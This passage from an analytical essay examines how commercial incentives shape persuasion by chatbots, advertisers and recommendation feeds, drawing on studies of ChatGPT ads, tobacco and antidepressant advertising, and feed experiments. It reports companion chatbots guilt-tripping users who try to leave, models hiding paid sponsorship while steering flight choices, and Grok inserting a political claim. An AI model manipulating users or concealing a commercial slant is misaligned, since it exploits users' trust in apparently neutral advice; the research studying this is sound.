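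Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an incentive to prolong conversations. For a Harvard study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chats for a while and then says goodbye. They sent its messages to real apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one type the chatbot implies that the user's leaving will hurt it, and in another it presses the user to answer a question.

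Such replies come when a user is about to end a session, so each one that persuades the user to stay increases the time spent on the app. The audit does not establish that tuning the models to increase this time produced the replies. Characters in fiction often protest when someone leaves, and a model trained on fiction might write similar lines without any tuning. Comparing each app with its base model would show what the app's owner had added.

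### Advertising in chatbots by late 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, 2026). The company announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and began showing ads on 9 February to American adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. It does not allow ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics.

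OpenAI's ad income grew quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* cites reports of about $100 million a year within six weeks, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, with ads in more than 40 countries. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company's goals are $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. In May OpenAI let advertisers bid for clicks, and by August most campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes. When advertisers pay for clicks instead of views, the platform earns more if users act on the ads they see.

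Other large companies have the same incentive. Google shows ads above, below and in some countries within its AI-written search summaries, and Microsoft shows them in Copilot's search answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Amazon Ads offers sponsored tiles that appear when someone asks the assistant Alexa+ to recommend a film. So premise 1 has good support in the case of purchases.

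*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in October 2026, analyses who sees ChatGPT's ads. According to *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, a trade report by Communicate on the underlying study, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 per cent for every extra $1,000 of median household income associated with an account, which compounds to about 18 per cent for every $10,000. The researchers could not establish why. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to settle that question.

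The audit found about three ads per hundred conversations. Deda, who works for the search marketing company SE Ranking, found ads on about a quarter of 50,006 commercial prompts. Her rate is probably higher because she asked only about commercial subjects, where advertisers want to appear.

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. The Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that the test involves some American advertisers and that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and separates them from ChatGPT's own answers. A user who reads the label knows whom the agent serves, but the agent can reply to each doubt the user raises, which an ordinary advertisement cannot do.

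### When money reaches the answer itself

The shopping assistants in the running example give advice that is itself biased towards a purchase. This differs from placing a labelled ad beside an answer, which does not change the answer. OpenAI, for example, states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Friedler and colleagues found that the ads were clearly separated from its text.

An operator can cause such a lean with an instruction. In flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, the instructions suggested favouring certain airlines, and 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. When a user asked for a flight with another airline, the models often brought up a sponsored one, and on average they concealed the sponsorship in 65 per cent of those cases. The researchers detected no false statements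 about price, duration or stopovers, so an audit of those facts alone would have missed the bias. The models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the user's interests, which suggests that they were following an instruction rather than calculating the company's profit. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a user's request of thirty tokens, or about twenty words, defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but users have no reason to make that request unless they suspect a bias.

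Advertisers can also influence a chatbot's answers by paying for content in the text it reads. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes *TIME* magazine's experiment with articles written for AI crawlers, in which brands can pay to include information. A chatbot that draws on such an article may drop the "sponsored" label from its answer. The AI search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material.

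If ads appear mostly in commercial conversations, a company that tunes its assistant for total income will tend to keep the versions that steer more conversations toward commercial topics. Of the ways advertising could shape answers, this one is closest to correlated persuasion, and it doesn't require anyone to pay for a particular answer. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and the studies of its ads do not test whether answers have become more commercial. Users of ChatGPT's free plan can turn off ads in return for fewer messages. If OpenAI assigned that setting at random for a month, researchers could compare the two groups' answers. But a model tuned for both groups at once would favour commercial topics equally in both, so researchers would also need answers from before the advertising began.

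Users may not notice when an answer contains advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which people did tasks with chatbots that worked ads into their replies. Depending on the version, 67 to 88 per cent noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising, and only 35 per cent felt able to tell which parts were ads. When the chatbot marked its ads with a "sponsored" icon, about half of the participants asked about the icon said they had not noticed it. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) adds that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of what they bought. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, and participants trusted the newer one more.

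### One owner's politics

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims himself. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that required a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies, and it began publishing Grok's instructions.

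The Grok episode showed that a few lines of text can put one political claim in front of a very large audience. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might bias its political answers towards its owner's views or towards a party that has paid the company. Either bias would be serious, but neither is by itself a shared incentive. OpenAI and Google had nothing to gain from people believing the claim about South Africa, and their chatbots did not promote it, so the bias was limited to Grok.

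The common component would include politics if the owners wanted the same thing. Copyright is a more likely example than South Africa, because most companies that train models on published text would gain if the public thought AI companies should not have to pay for it.

### The value of being trusted

Owners also gain from being trusted, which gives them a reason not to let their systems slant their answers. An assistant known for pushing products would lose users and, eventually, sales. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star" and reported in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Anthropic has kept its chatbot free of advertising and uses this in its marketing.

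How much this restrains a company depends on how the cost of lost trust grows. Suppose each point of push earns a company €10 million, while lost trust costs it €2 million times the square of the push. Five points would then earn nothing overall, and the most profitable push would be 2.5 points, which nets €12.5 million. If lost trust cost twice as much, the best push would halve to 1.25 points but not fall to zero. But if any push, however small, cost at least a further €15 million, the company would do best not to push at all. OpenAI's public promise that ads never influence answers could work this way, since even a small proven influence would break it.

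That protection works only if someone can prove the influence. Users noticed Grok's outbursts and GPT-4o's flattery at once, and both companies acted within days. Users would hardly notice two extra purchase recommendations in a hundred, and a survey of their trust would not reveal the change. Trust also makes a hidden bias more profitable, because people are more likely to follow advice from a source they believe is neutral. If the bias results from months of small tests, the company may have put its reputation at risk without anyone deciding to.

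Some observers doubt that the promises will last. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* urges readers to be as sceptical of OpenAI's claims about its advertising as of the advertising itself. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, from the market research company Forrester, predicts that rising costs will push Anthropic towards advertising too. For now, Anthropic's restraint is evidence against these forecasts. If that restraint lasts, users will have at least one large assistant whose owner earns nothing from advertisers, though this will help only those who notice a difference.

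## How rival advertisers enlarge a whole market

Rival advertisers are independent persuaders whose aims partly overlap. A coffee roaster's posters can win customers from other roasters and persuade tea drinkers to try coffee. When every roaster puts up posters, the customers they take from each other largely cancel out, but the total number of coffee drinkers grows. Taking a rival's customers is like the part of a shopping assistant's push that is specific to that assistant, and winning over tea drinkers is like the common component, which all the assistants share.

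### Share and size

Suppose a town has two coffee roasters, A and B, with 100 regular customers each. An advertising campaign by either one takes eight customers from the other and draws in four people who did not drink coffee before. Three of the four go to the advertiser and one goes to its rival. Each customer is worth €100 a year, and a campaign costs €500.

| | A's customers | B's customers | Coffee drinkers | A's gain after costs | B's gain after costs |
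|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advertises | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A advertises | 111 | 93 | 204 | +€600 | −€700 |
| Both advertise | 104 | 104 | 208 | −€100 | −€100 |

Whatever B does, A is €600 better off if it advertises, and the same holds for B. So both advertise, and each ends up €100 poorer than if neither had. The town gains eight coffee drinkers as a by-product of this competition for market share, but they bring in only €800, and the two campaigns cost €1,000.

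The outcome is different if a campaign draws in eight newcomers, who split evenly between the roasters, and takes nobody from the rival. The roaster that pays €500 gets back only €400, so neither advertises, even though the two together would gain €300 from a single campaign. Economists call this free riding, because each firm would rather let the other pay.

Even if rival firms would all gain from higher demand, we therefore can't reliably predict that they will all promote it without knowing how much of the gain goes to the firm that does the persuading. Ten companies may all profit when more people want new phones, but each will do little to increase that demand unless doing so also increases its own sales.

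How much of advertising's effect is on market share rather than market size also depends on how broadly one defines the market. In *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (2003), the economist Henry Saffer points out that when advertising raises a whole industry's sales, the money must come from other industries. If tea merchants advertise as much as coffee roasters, the shifts between their industries may cancel too. All the adverts would still encourage people to buy something rather than save the money or work less.

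### Galbraith and Hayek

"The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958) by the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith, makes this wider kind of claim about producers as a whole. As a society grows richer, he argued, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them. This can happen passively, when people see what their neighbours own, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. A hungry man does not need to be told that he wants food, so Galbraith thought persuasion worked only on people who already had enough. He concluded that nobody can defend higher production as a way to satisfy wants that production itself created. He compared anyone who tries to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning.

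The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody longed for novels before anyone had written one, but that does not make a taste for Jane Austen trivial. He also accused Galbraith of vague wording. Saying that wants "depend on" production suggests that producers determine them, and Hayek thought no producer could. Each one tries, but its success depends on what the others do and on many other influences. He granted that the "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers form one element of the environment that shapes people's wants.

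Hayek's argument about the limits of a single producer's influence is sound, but it does not address the combined influence of producers. Neither roaster can determine how many people in the town drink coffee, yet the number still rises. His concession about joint efforts nearly describes correlated persuasion. He considered those efforts a minor influence but gave no measurements, so the size of their effect remains an empirical question.

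Hayek expected little harm because consumers can still choose among all the offers and because the example of other people would soon outweigh pressure from any one producer. Both protect people mainly against influence that is specific to one seller. Somebody who has seen only A's posters may have neighbours who drink B's coffee, and their example will weaken the preference for A. But those neighbours also drink coffee, so their example strengthens the message that the two roasters share. The neighbours' example would offset that message only if enough of them had resisted it, or if the tea merchants had persuaded them first.

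His argument about value still holds. People can be glad to have a want that they learned from a seller, so showing that adverts enlarge a market does not by itself prove harm.

### Antidepressants

Measuring how much adverts enlarge a market is hard because companies advertise most where they already expect to sell. Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, got around this problem by comparing antidepressant prescriptions from 1997 to 2003 in neighbouring counties along 153 borders between American television markets. Each county receives the local stations of one market, so households a few miles apart on either side of a border can see different adverts. Shapiro allowed for each side's usual level of prescribing and measured how prescriptions changed when advertising on one side rose or fell. Television adverts for antidepressants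 began in 1999, and only three companies ran any.

At low levels of advertising, an extra dollar per 100 residents raised monthly prescriptions of the advertised drug by about 2.4 per cent. When rivals spent the extra dollar, prescriptions of the same drug still rose by about 1.6 per cent. Shapiro built a model in which a patient decides whether to take an antidepressant, then chooses a type, then a brand. According to the model, an extra dollar per 100 people spent on advertising Zoloft in January 2002 immediately led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions, of which only about 20,000 were for Zoloft.

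The growth of the market also lasted longer than the gain in share. In the model, the fraction of an advert's effect that remains after *n* months is

*λⁿ*

where *λ* is 0.68 for the decision to take an antidepressant and 0.32 for the choice of brand. Two months after an advert, about 46 per cent of its effect on the market is left but only 10 per cent of its effect on the choice of brand. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #23* illustrates the pattern with round numbers much larger than the measured effects. Before a campaign, 5 per cent of people take Prozac and 15 per cent take other antidepressants. Soon afterwards the figures are 9 and 21 per cent, and in the long run they are 7.5 and 22.5 per cent. Prozac's share of the market rises from 25 to 30 per cent and then falls back to 25, while the market stays half as large again as it was.

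Since so much of the benefit went to competitors, companies had a reason to let others pay. Shapiro found that when rivals spent an extra dollar per 100 people in a market, a company cut its own spending there by about three cents. In a simulation, an industry-wide cooperative, like those that promote milk or beef, bought four times as much advertising as competing companies would, and the market grew by 18 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because the simulation assumes that companies take full advantage of each other's adverts. Still, they suggest that competing companies advertised less than they would have if they had coordinated, whereas the two coffee roasters advertised more than they would have if they could have agreed.

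The effect of advertising on rivals also seems to depend on the audience. A doctoral thesis from Purdue University, *The effects of physician and consumer advertising on prescription drug demand*, covered 105 drugs between 2000 and 2003. Advertising to consumers had a 15 per cent spillover to competing drugs, but promotion to doctors took prescriptions away from competing drugs. This makes sense if doctors choosing between two drugs have already decided to prescribe something, while consumers may not yet have thought of seeing a doctor.

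Antidepressant adverts are unusually likely to produce spillovers. Because of American rules on content, most of each advert covers the illness, how the drug works and its side effects, so viewers may remember the condition and forget the brand. The doctor then decides what to prescribe. A company whose advert leads straight to its own checkout page probably keeps more of the new customers it attracts.

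The larger market may also have been good for patients. Shapiro's later paper, *Promoting Wellness* (2022), estimated that 10 per cent more antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 per cent more new prescriptions, worth $32 million, and then to a fall in absence from work worth about $770 million. It found no detectable increase in adverse effects. A benefit 24 times the value of the prescriptions is surprisingly large and calls for some caution, but the result fits many doctors' view that depression is undertreated. Rival companies can push people in the same direction for their own profit and still leave them better off.

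### Advertising and life satisfaction

Galbraith's claim was about advertising as a whole, and comparing places across a television border can't isolate the effect of all advertising. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) instead compares countries over time. It combines national advertising spending with surveys of about 900,000 people in 27 countries between 1980 and 2011. Respondents chose one of four answers to a question about life satisfaction, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. The analysis controls for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in the same year, income, unemployment, and personal characteristics such as age and marriage.

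Life satisfaction tended to fall after advertising rose. The coefficient on the logarithm of advertising over the previous three years was −0.097, so doubling spending is associated with a fall of about 0.07 points (0.097 × ln 2). Michel and colleagues give 0.09 points, or 3 per cent, using a rougher approximation. They estimate that being unemployed lowers a person's score by 0.38 points, but unemployment affects a minority, whereas nearly everyone sees adverts.

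This evidence is weaker than the large number of respondents suggests. Everybody in a country in a given year has the same advertising figure, so the comparison rests on a few hundred combinations of country and year. The spending was not randomly assigned, and Michel and colleagues say a strict causal reading is not possible. They checked that the business cycle did not explain the result and that earlier life satisfaction did not predict later advertising. But when they separated the media, only newspaper and magazine advertising had a large and statistically significant negative association. If adverts make people unhappy by creating desires they cannot meet, one would expect television adverts to have a similar effect. The data also cannot separate adverts that shift customers between brands from adverts that make people want more things. The study is consistent with Galbraith's view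 but only weakly supports it.

### The cigarette companies' defence

Whether cigarette companies' ordinary brand advertising increases smoking is a separate question from their conspiracy to deny its dangers. According to Lancaster and Lancaster in *The Economics Of Tobacco Advertising*, the industry has typically argued that adverts move smokers between brands and have little or no effect on how much people smoke overall.

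In *Written Direct*, his testimony for the companies in the US government's case against Philip Morris and others, Richard Semenik argued that cigarettes were a mature market in which firms fight over shares of stagnant sales. Another expert, Krugman, had testified that it "defied logic" to think the industry had spent about $12.5 billion on advertising and promotion in 2002 only to reach existing adult smokers. The coffee example supports Semenik on this point, since rivals can spend heavily to defend their shares even when total sales never change. But it also shows that a fight over shares can enlarge a market even if no firm intends it to, so the companies' motives cannot establish what effect their adverts had.

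Cigarette makers' resistance to advertising bans is stronger evidence that adverts enlarge the whole market. If adverts only moved smokers between brands, a ban would have saved the industry billions without reducing its total sales. Yet RJR-MacDonald went to court to fight Canada's ban. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company with a growing brand could lose from a ban even if total sales stayed the same, and all the companies may have feared that a ban would make smoking less respectable.

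A record of the US Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health lists several ways in which brand adverts can increase smoking in general. They make smoking look normal and less dangerous, and they make magazines that depend on advertising income less willing to discuss its health effects. New brands aimed at particular groups can also attract people who did not smoke. According to a 1986 article from the Cato Institute, most cigarette adverts promoted the pleasures of smoking and mentioned its hazards only where the law required it. The exceptions were indirect hints from brands with very low tar, which could hope to profit from smokers' worries. Most brands had no such reason to mention the hazards, so rivals' adverts did not make up for each other's silence.

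### What advertising bans did to smoking

Studies of advertising budgets have not resolved the dispute. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries* (Blecher, 2008) lists 35 studies of tobacco advertising spending and consumption. In 18 of them researchers found no significant effect, and in the other 17 they found that advertising increased consumption.

Saffer thinks the type of data explains much of the disagreement. Each extra advert probably has less effect than the one before it, and cigarette companies advertised so heavily that a little more or less made hardly any difference. National spending also varied little from year to year. Local spending varied more, and researchers who used local figures generally found an effect. If Saffer is right, studies of national budgets could miss even a large effect, and a better test is to see what happens when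 most of the advertising disappears.

Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, tested whether advertising bans reduce tobacco consumption, using data from 22 mostly rich countries. They counted how many of seven channels each country had closed to tobacco companies: television, radio, print, outdoor adverts, cinema, displays in shops and sponsorship. A limited ban covered three or four channels, and a comprehensive ban covered at least five. Comprehensive bans reduced consumption by about 6.3 per cent. Limited bans had little or no effect, because companies barred from television can move their money to billboards and sponsorship. Saffer adds that they may even spend more than before to make up for losing their best channels.

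Blecher applied the same classification to 51 countries between 1990 and 2003 and then analysed the developing countries separately.

| Study | Countries | Limited bans | Comprehensive bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 22, mostly rich | Little or no effect | −6.3% |
| Blecher, all countries | 51 | No significant effect | −6.7% |
| Blecher, developing countries | 29 | −13.6% | −23.5% |

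Blecher suggests that bans had a larger effect in developing countries because people there knew less about the dangers of smoking, so adverts had more influence on them. But the estimate for limited bans in these countries is based on very few cases. Only one of the 30 developing countries in the data had a limited ban in 1990, and none did by 2005.

The results for rich countries are also fragile. As Blecher recounts, Saffer and Chaloupka found no reliable effect when they used all the years from 1970 to 1992. They found the reduction when they used only the years from 1984, reasoning that few countries had strong bans before then. The effects that Blecher estimated mostly disappeared in models that accounted for the previous year's smoking, which matters because cigarettes are addictive. A small effect of comprehensive bans in developing countries remained, but the statistical evidence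 for it was weak. If a ban works slowly, by reducing the number of people who start smoking, its effect would be hard to detect in such a model.

Other researchers dispute that bans reduce smoking. Michael Stewart, a consultant who had worked for a confederation of European cigarette manufacturers, found in 1993 that consumption was 3.8 per cent higher where a ban was in force. He treated all bans alike, regardless of how many advertising channels they closed. In 2003 Jon Nelson found no effect in 20 rich countries and proposed that the causation is reversed, with governments banning adverts once smoking has declined and smokers have lost political influence. Blecher criticises Nelson for reporting results selectively and for not allowing for worldwide changes in attitudes over time. Nelson's objection is still serious, particularly because governments often introduce bans together with higher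 taxes and restrictions on smoking in public.

Reviews of the evidence have reached different conclusions too. The *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* covered four reviews of advertising bans, and none found a clear reduction in smoking. But a presentation by Economics for Health (2017) reports a large international monograph's conclusions that tobacco marketing causes people to smoke and that, in rich countries, comprehensive bans reduce smoking while partial bans do little or nothing.

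In *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence, initiation*, Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 16 studies. Bans were associated with 20 per cent lower odds of being a smoker and a 37 per cent lower risk of starting, but had no clear association with quitting. One would expect this if adverts enlarge the market mainly by bringing in newcomers, though only three studies looked at quitting. The results varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any particular country. According to the BMJ Group, which announced the findings, most of the studies were observational and assessed only partial bans. Such large reductions from mostly partial bans are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that partial bans achieve little.

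The evidence makes it likely that cigarette adverts did more than move smokers between brands. In rich countries, a comprehensive ban probably reduces consumption by a few per cent, but the studies cannot rule out that other policies caused some or all of the fall.

### From adverts to advice

The ten shopping assistants are more like the first pair of coffee roasters than the makers of antidepressants. Each owner collects the commission on purchases its own assistant prompts, so it has little reason to wait for rivals to do the persuading. Free riding should restrain owners more when the belief is broad, such as support for lighter AI regulation.

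An assistant can also shrink a market, and sellers rarely pay for adverts that do this. When a user asks whether an old phone will last another winter, the honest answer may be yes, and the user may then put off buying a new one. Sellers' adverts encourage buying, but whether an assistant does so depends on how its owner has tuned it.

The largest difference between advertising and an assistant's advice is that people can usually recognise an advert. A television viewer knows that the maker of Zoloft paid for the commercial and can discount its claims. Somebody who asks an assistant for advice has less reason to be on guard, and even adverts placed inside a chatbot's replies can go unnoticed. Measurements of advertising's effects come from audiences who mostly knew they were being sold something, so these measurements may understate how persuasive the same message could be as apparently neutral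 advice. However, an assistant's owner has more trust to lose than an advertiser does with a single television commercial.

Bias in assistants' advice is also harder to measure than advertising. Shapiro could buy figures for advertising spending in each television market, and tobacco researchers could count the advertising channels that a government had closed. A bias of two extra purchase recommendations in every hundred would not appear in any advertising budget. A government could ban sponsored answers, but assistants might still favour purchases if their owners earned a commission on each sale. Lawmakers would then have to regulate the commission or test the advice, because banning all product recommendations would probably be impractical.

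## Recommendation feeds tuned to the same measure

Most large social media companies sell advertising, so they gain when people spend longer on their feeds. The shopping assistants' commissions depend on users believing that a purchase is worth making, but a feed's owner can earn as much from a user whose politics move left as from one whose politics move right, if both keep scrolling. A shared interest in attention would therefore push opinion in the same direction across platforms only if posts with a particular message held attention better on all of them.

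### How a feed ranks posts

According to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, platforms choose posts largely by predicting which ones will bring views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. When someone opens an app, the software gathers candidate posts, and a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to react to each one. The software then combines the estimates into a score, which in a simple version is

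*score = a × P(like) + b × P(comment)*

where the company chooses the weights *a* and *b*. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's garden photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. For an angry post about the town council, the chances are 8 and 5 per cent. If a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.58, so the angry post comes first. If a comment counts for only 2, the photo comes first, by 0.22 to 0.18. Two companies that both rank by engagement can therefore show the same person different things if they weight comments differently.

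### The loop between feed and user

A feed's choices also affect the data that its model learns from. Suppose one video is about replacing a phone's battery, another is about unboxing a new phone, and one viewer in ten would watch either to the end. The feed shows each to 100 people. By chance, 7 finish the battery video and 13 finish the unboxing video, so the feed starts showing the unboxing video far more often. With more viewers, the estimate for that video soon settles at 10 per cent. But that is still higher than the 7 per cent estimate for the battery video, so the feed hardly ever shows the battery video again and never collects enough data to correct its low estimate.

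*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with communities of 100 users. Each user picked one item per round, based on a fairly accurate idea of their own tastes and each item's place in the list. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth had to appeal to the user about six times as much. The researchers either trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it every round from the tenth onwards, so that it kept learning from choices it had influenced. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making them any better for the users. Those who benefited least tended to be the users whose choices had become most like other people's.

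The simulated users' tastes never changed, so people's choices can converge without anyone changing their mind. Each platform also has its own loop. On a rival platform, the battery video might have had the lucky start, and that platform's users would have converged on repairs. Separate loops favour the same video only if it holds people's attention better everywhere or if something else connects the platforms.

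Later simulations used real consumption data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, modelled purchases on Amazon and found that the feedback loop made each person's basket more varied but concentrated total demand on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which covers online retail and music, instead reports that each person's consumption grew less varied over time under every recommender tested. It separates the effect of more people adopting recommendations from that of the loop running longer, and finds that adoption mainly sets the starting level of variety.

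There is also evidence of the loop on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept adjusting their feeds afterwards. This made the platform more engaging than before, which the campaign's designers had not intended.

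### Users who are easier to predict

A recommender can raise engagement by finding posts that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them. A recommender also does better with people who choose predictably, because it wastes fewer recommendations on them.

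In their simulation, users' choices became less random as their tastes approached certain points. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with a long-horizon one, trained to maximise engagement over a whole series of choices. The long-horizon recommender drew users strongly towards one region of taste and earned a total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the researchers scored the chosen items by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-horizon recommender's users were happily engaging with things they would not have valued at the start.

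Carroll and colleagues then added a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, and engagement fell to 5.28. They call this drop slight, but it is about 30 per cent of the long-horizon recommender's engagement, which few companies would give up willingly. The simulation shows only what could happen, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement.

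Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of this in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 by measuring how hard it was for users to change their preferences. The measured difficulty increased over the period. However, Rystrøm analysed only users who had changed their preferences, and the ratings cannot show whether Amazon's commercial incentive caused the increase. A comparison with a non-commercial recommender, such as a public library's, would be more informative.

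Users may also be able to protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model of people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose. In the model, users could avoid being persuaded by following recommendations less and less, but not by keeping to a fixed rule. This strategy is little help to someone who hasn't noticed their tastes changing.

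Such shifts would be common to several platforms if the same tastes were easy to serve on all of them. For example, if people who like outrage are more predictable on every app, every recommender can score better by encouraging outrage. But the companies will pull users in different directions if their models just happen to be good at predicting different tastes.

### Format, content and opinion

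Rival feeds have converged in format. After TikTok's success with short vertical videos, Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the following month. But feeds with the same format can still differ widely in content. Just before the German federal election of February 2025, Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini created the same five user profiles on TikTok and Instagram and collected 1,000 short videos for *Filtered for You*. About 51 per cent of TikTok's recommendations were political, compared with 37 per cent of Instagram's. The profile with no interest in politics was shown no political videos on TikTok, but 18 per cent of its Instagram recommendations were political.

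Feeds have also converged, though less completely, in the kind of content they promote. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which sensational, moralising or toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other political side, drew more engagement. A feed that ranks by engagement should favour such posts whoever owns it. But platforms have differed in how much political content they promote. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared what users saw in 2023 with X's algorithm on and with a chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, and more of them were political. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that people on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 saw more political content when researchers moved them to a chronological feed,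 so Meta's algorithms had been showing them less.

Neither kind of convergence establishes that feeds move opinion in one direction, because an angry post can attack the government or the opposition.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The Meta experiment ran for about three months during the 2020 US election, with more than 20,000 consenting users each on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers moved some users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In related experiments, researchers limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts, and again found no clear effect on attitudes.

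These results come from turning an algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they may not mean that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues also tested turning one on. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

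Among that quarter, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The switch did not change which party they supported. Among people who had started with the algorithm, turning it off had no significant effect on political views, much as in the Meta experiment.

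The accounts that people follow probably explain part of this difference. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so turning the algorithm off does not remove the activists' posts. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm than in those of users who had not. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may also react differently to an algorithm than people who had kept the default.

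So the Meta null result neither rules out nor demonstrates a lasting effect from first exposure to Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm. The two experiments also differed in platform, year and outcome. The effect on X appeared in opinions about particular issues, which are probably easier to change than party loyalty.

Other researchers have used browser extensions to rerank the posts a platform delivers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Northeastern Global News reports that participants who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

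Stray and colleagues changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension gave 9,386 people either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or reliable news. Together the alternatives reduced affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other, by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points, which is as much as it has typically grown over two and a half years in the United States. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing the feeds in the phone apps as well might have had a larger effect.

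This was a rare test of several feeds changing together, and it suggests that a common change in ranking can slightly change how people feel about the parties. It does not measure how much the existing feeds affect those feelings, because it compared them with rankings designed to calm people, not with neutral ones. The results concern feelings about the parties, not whether people moved left or right. As with flattery in chatbots, any common effect found this way would be on how strongly people feel.

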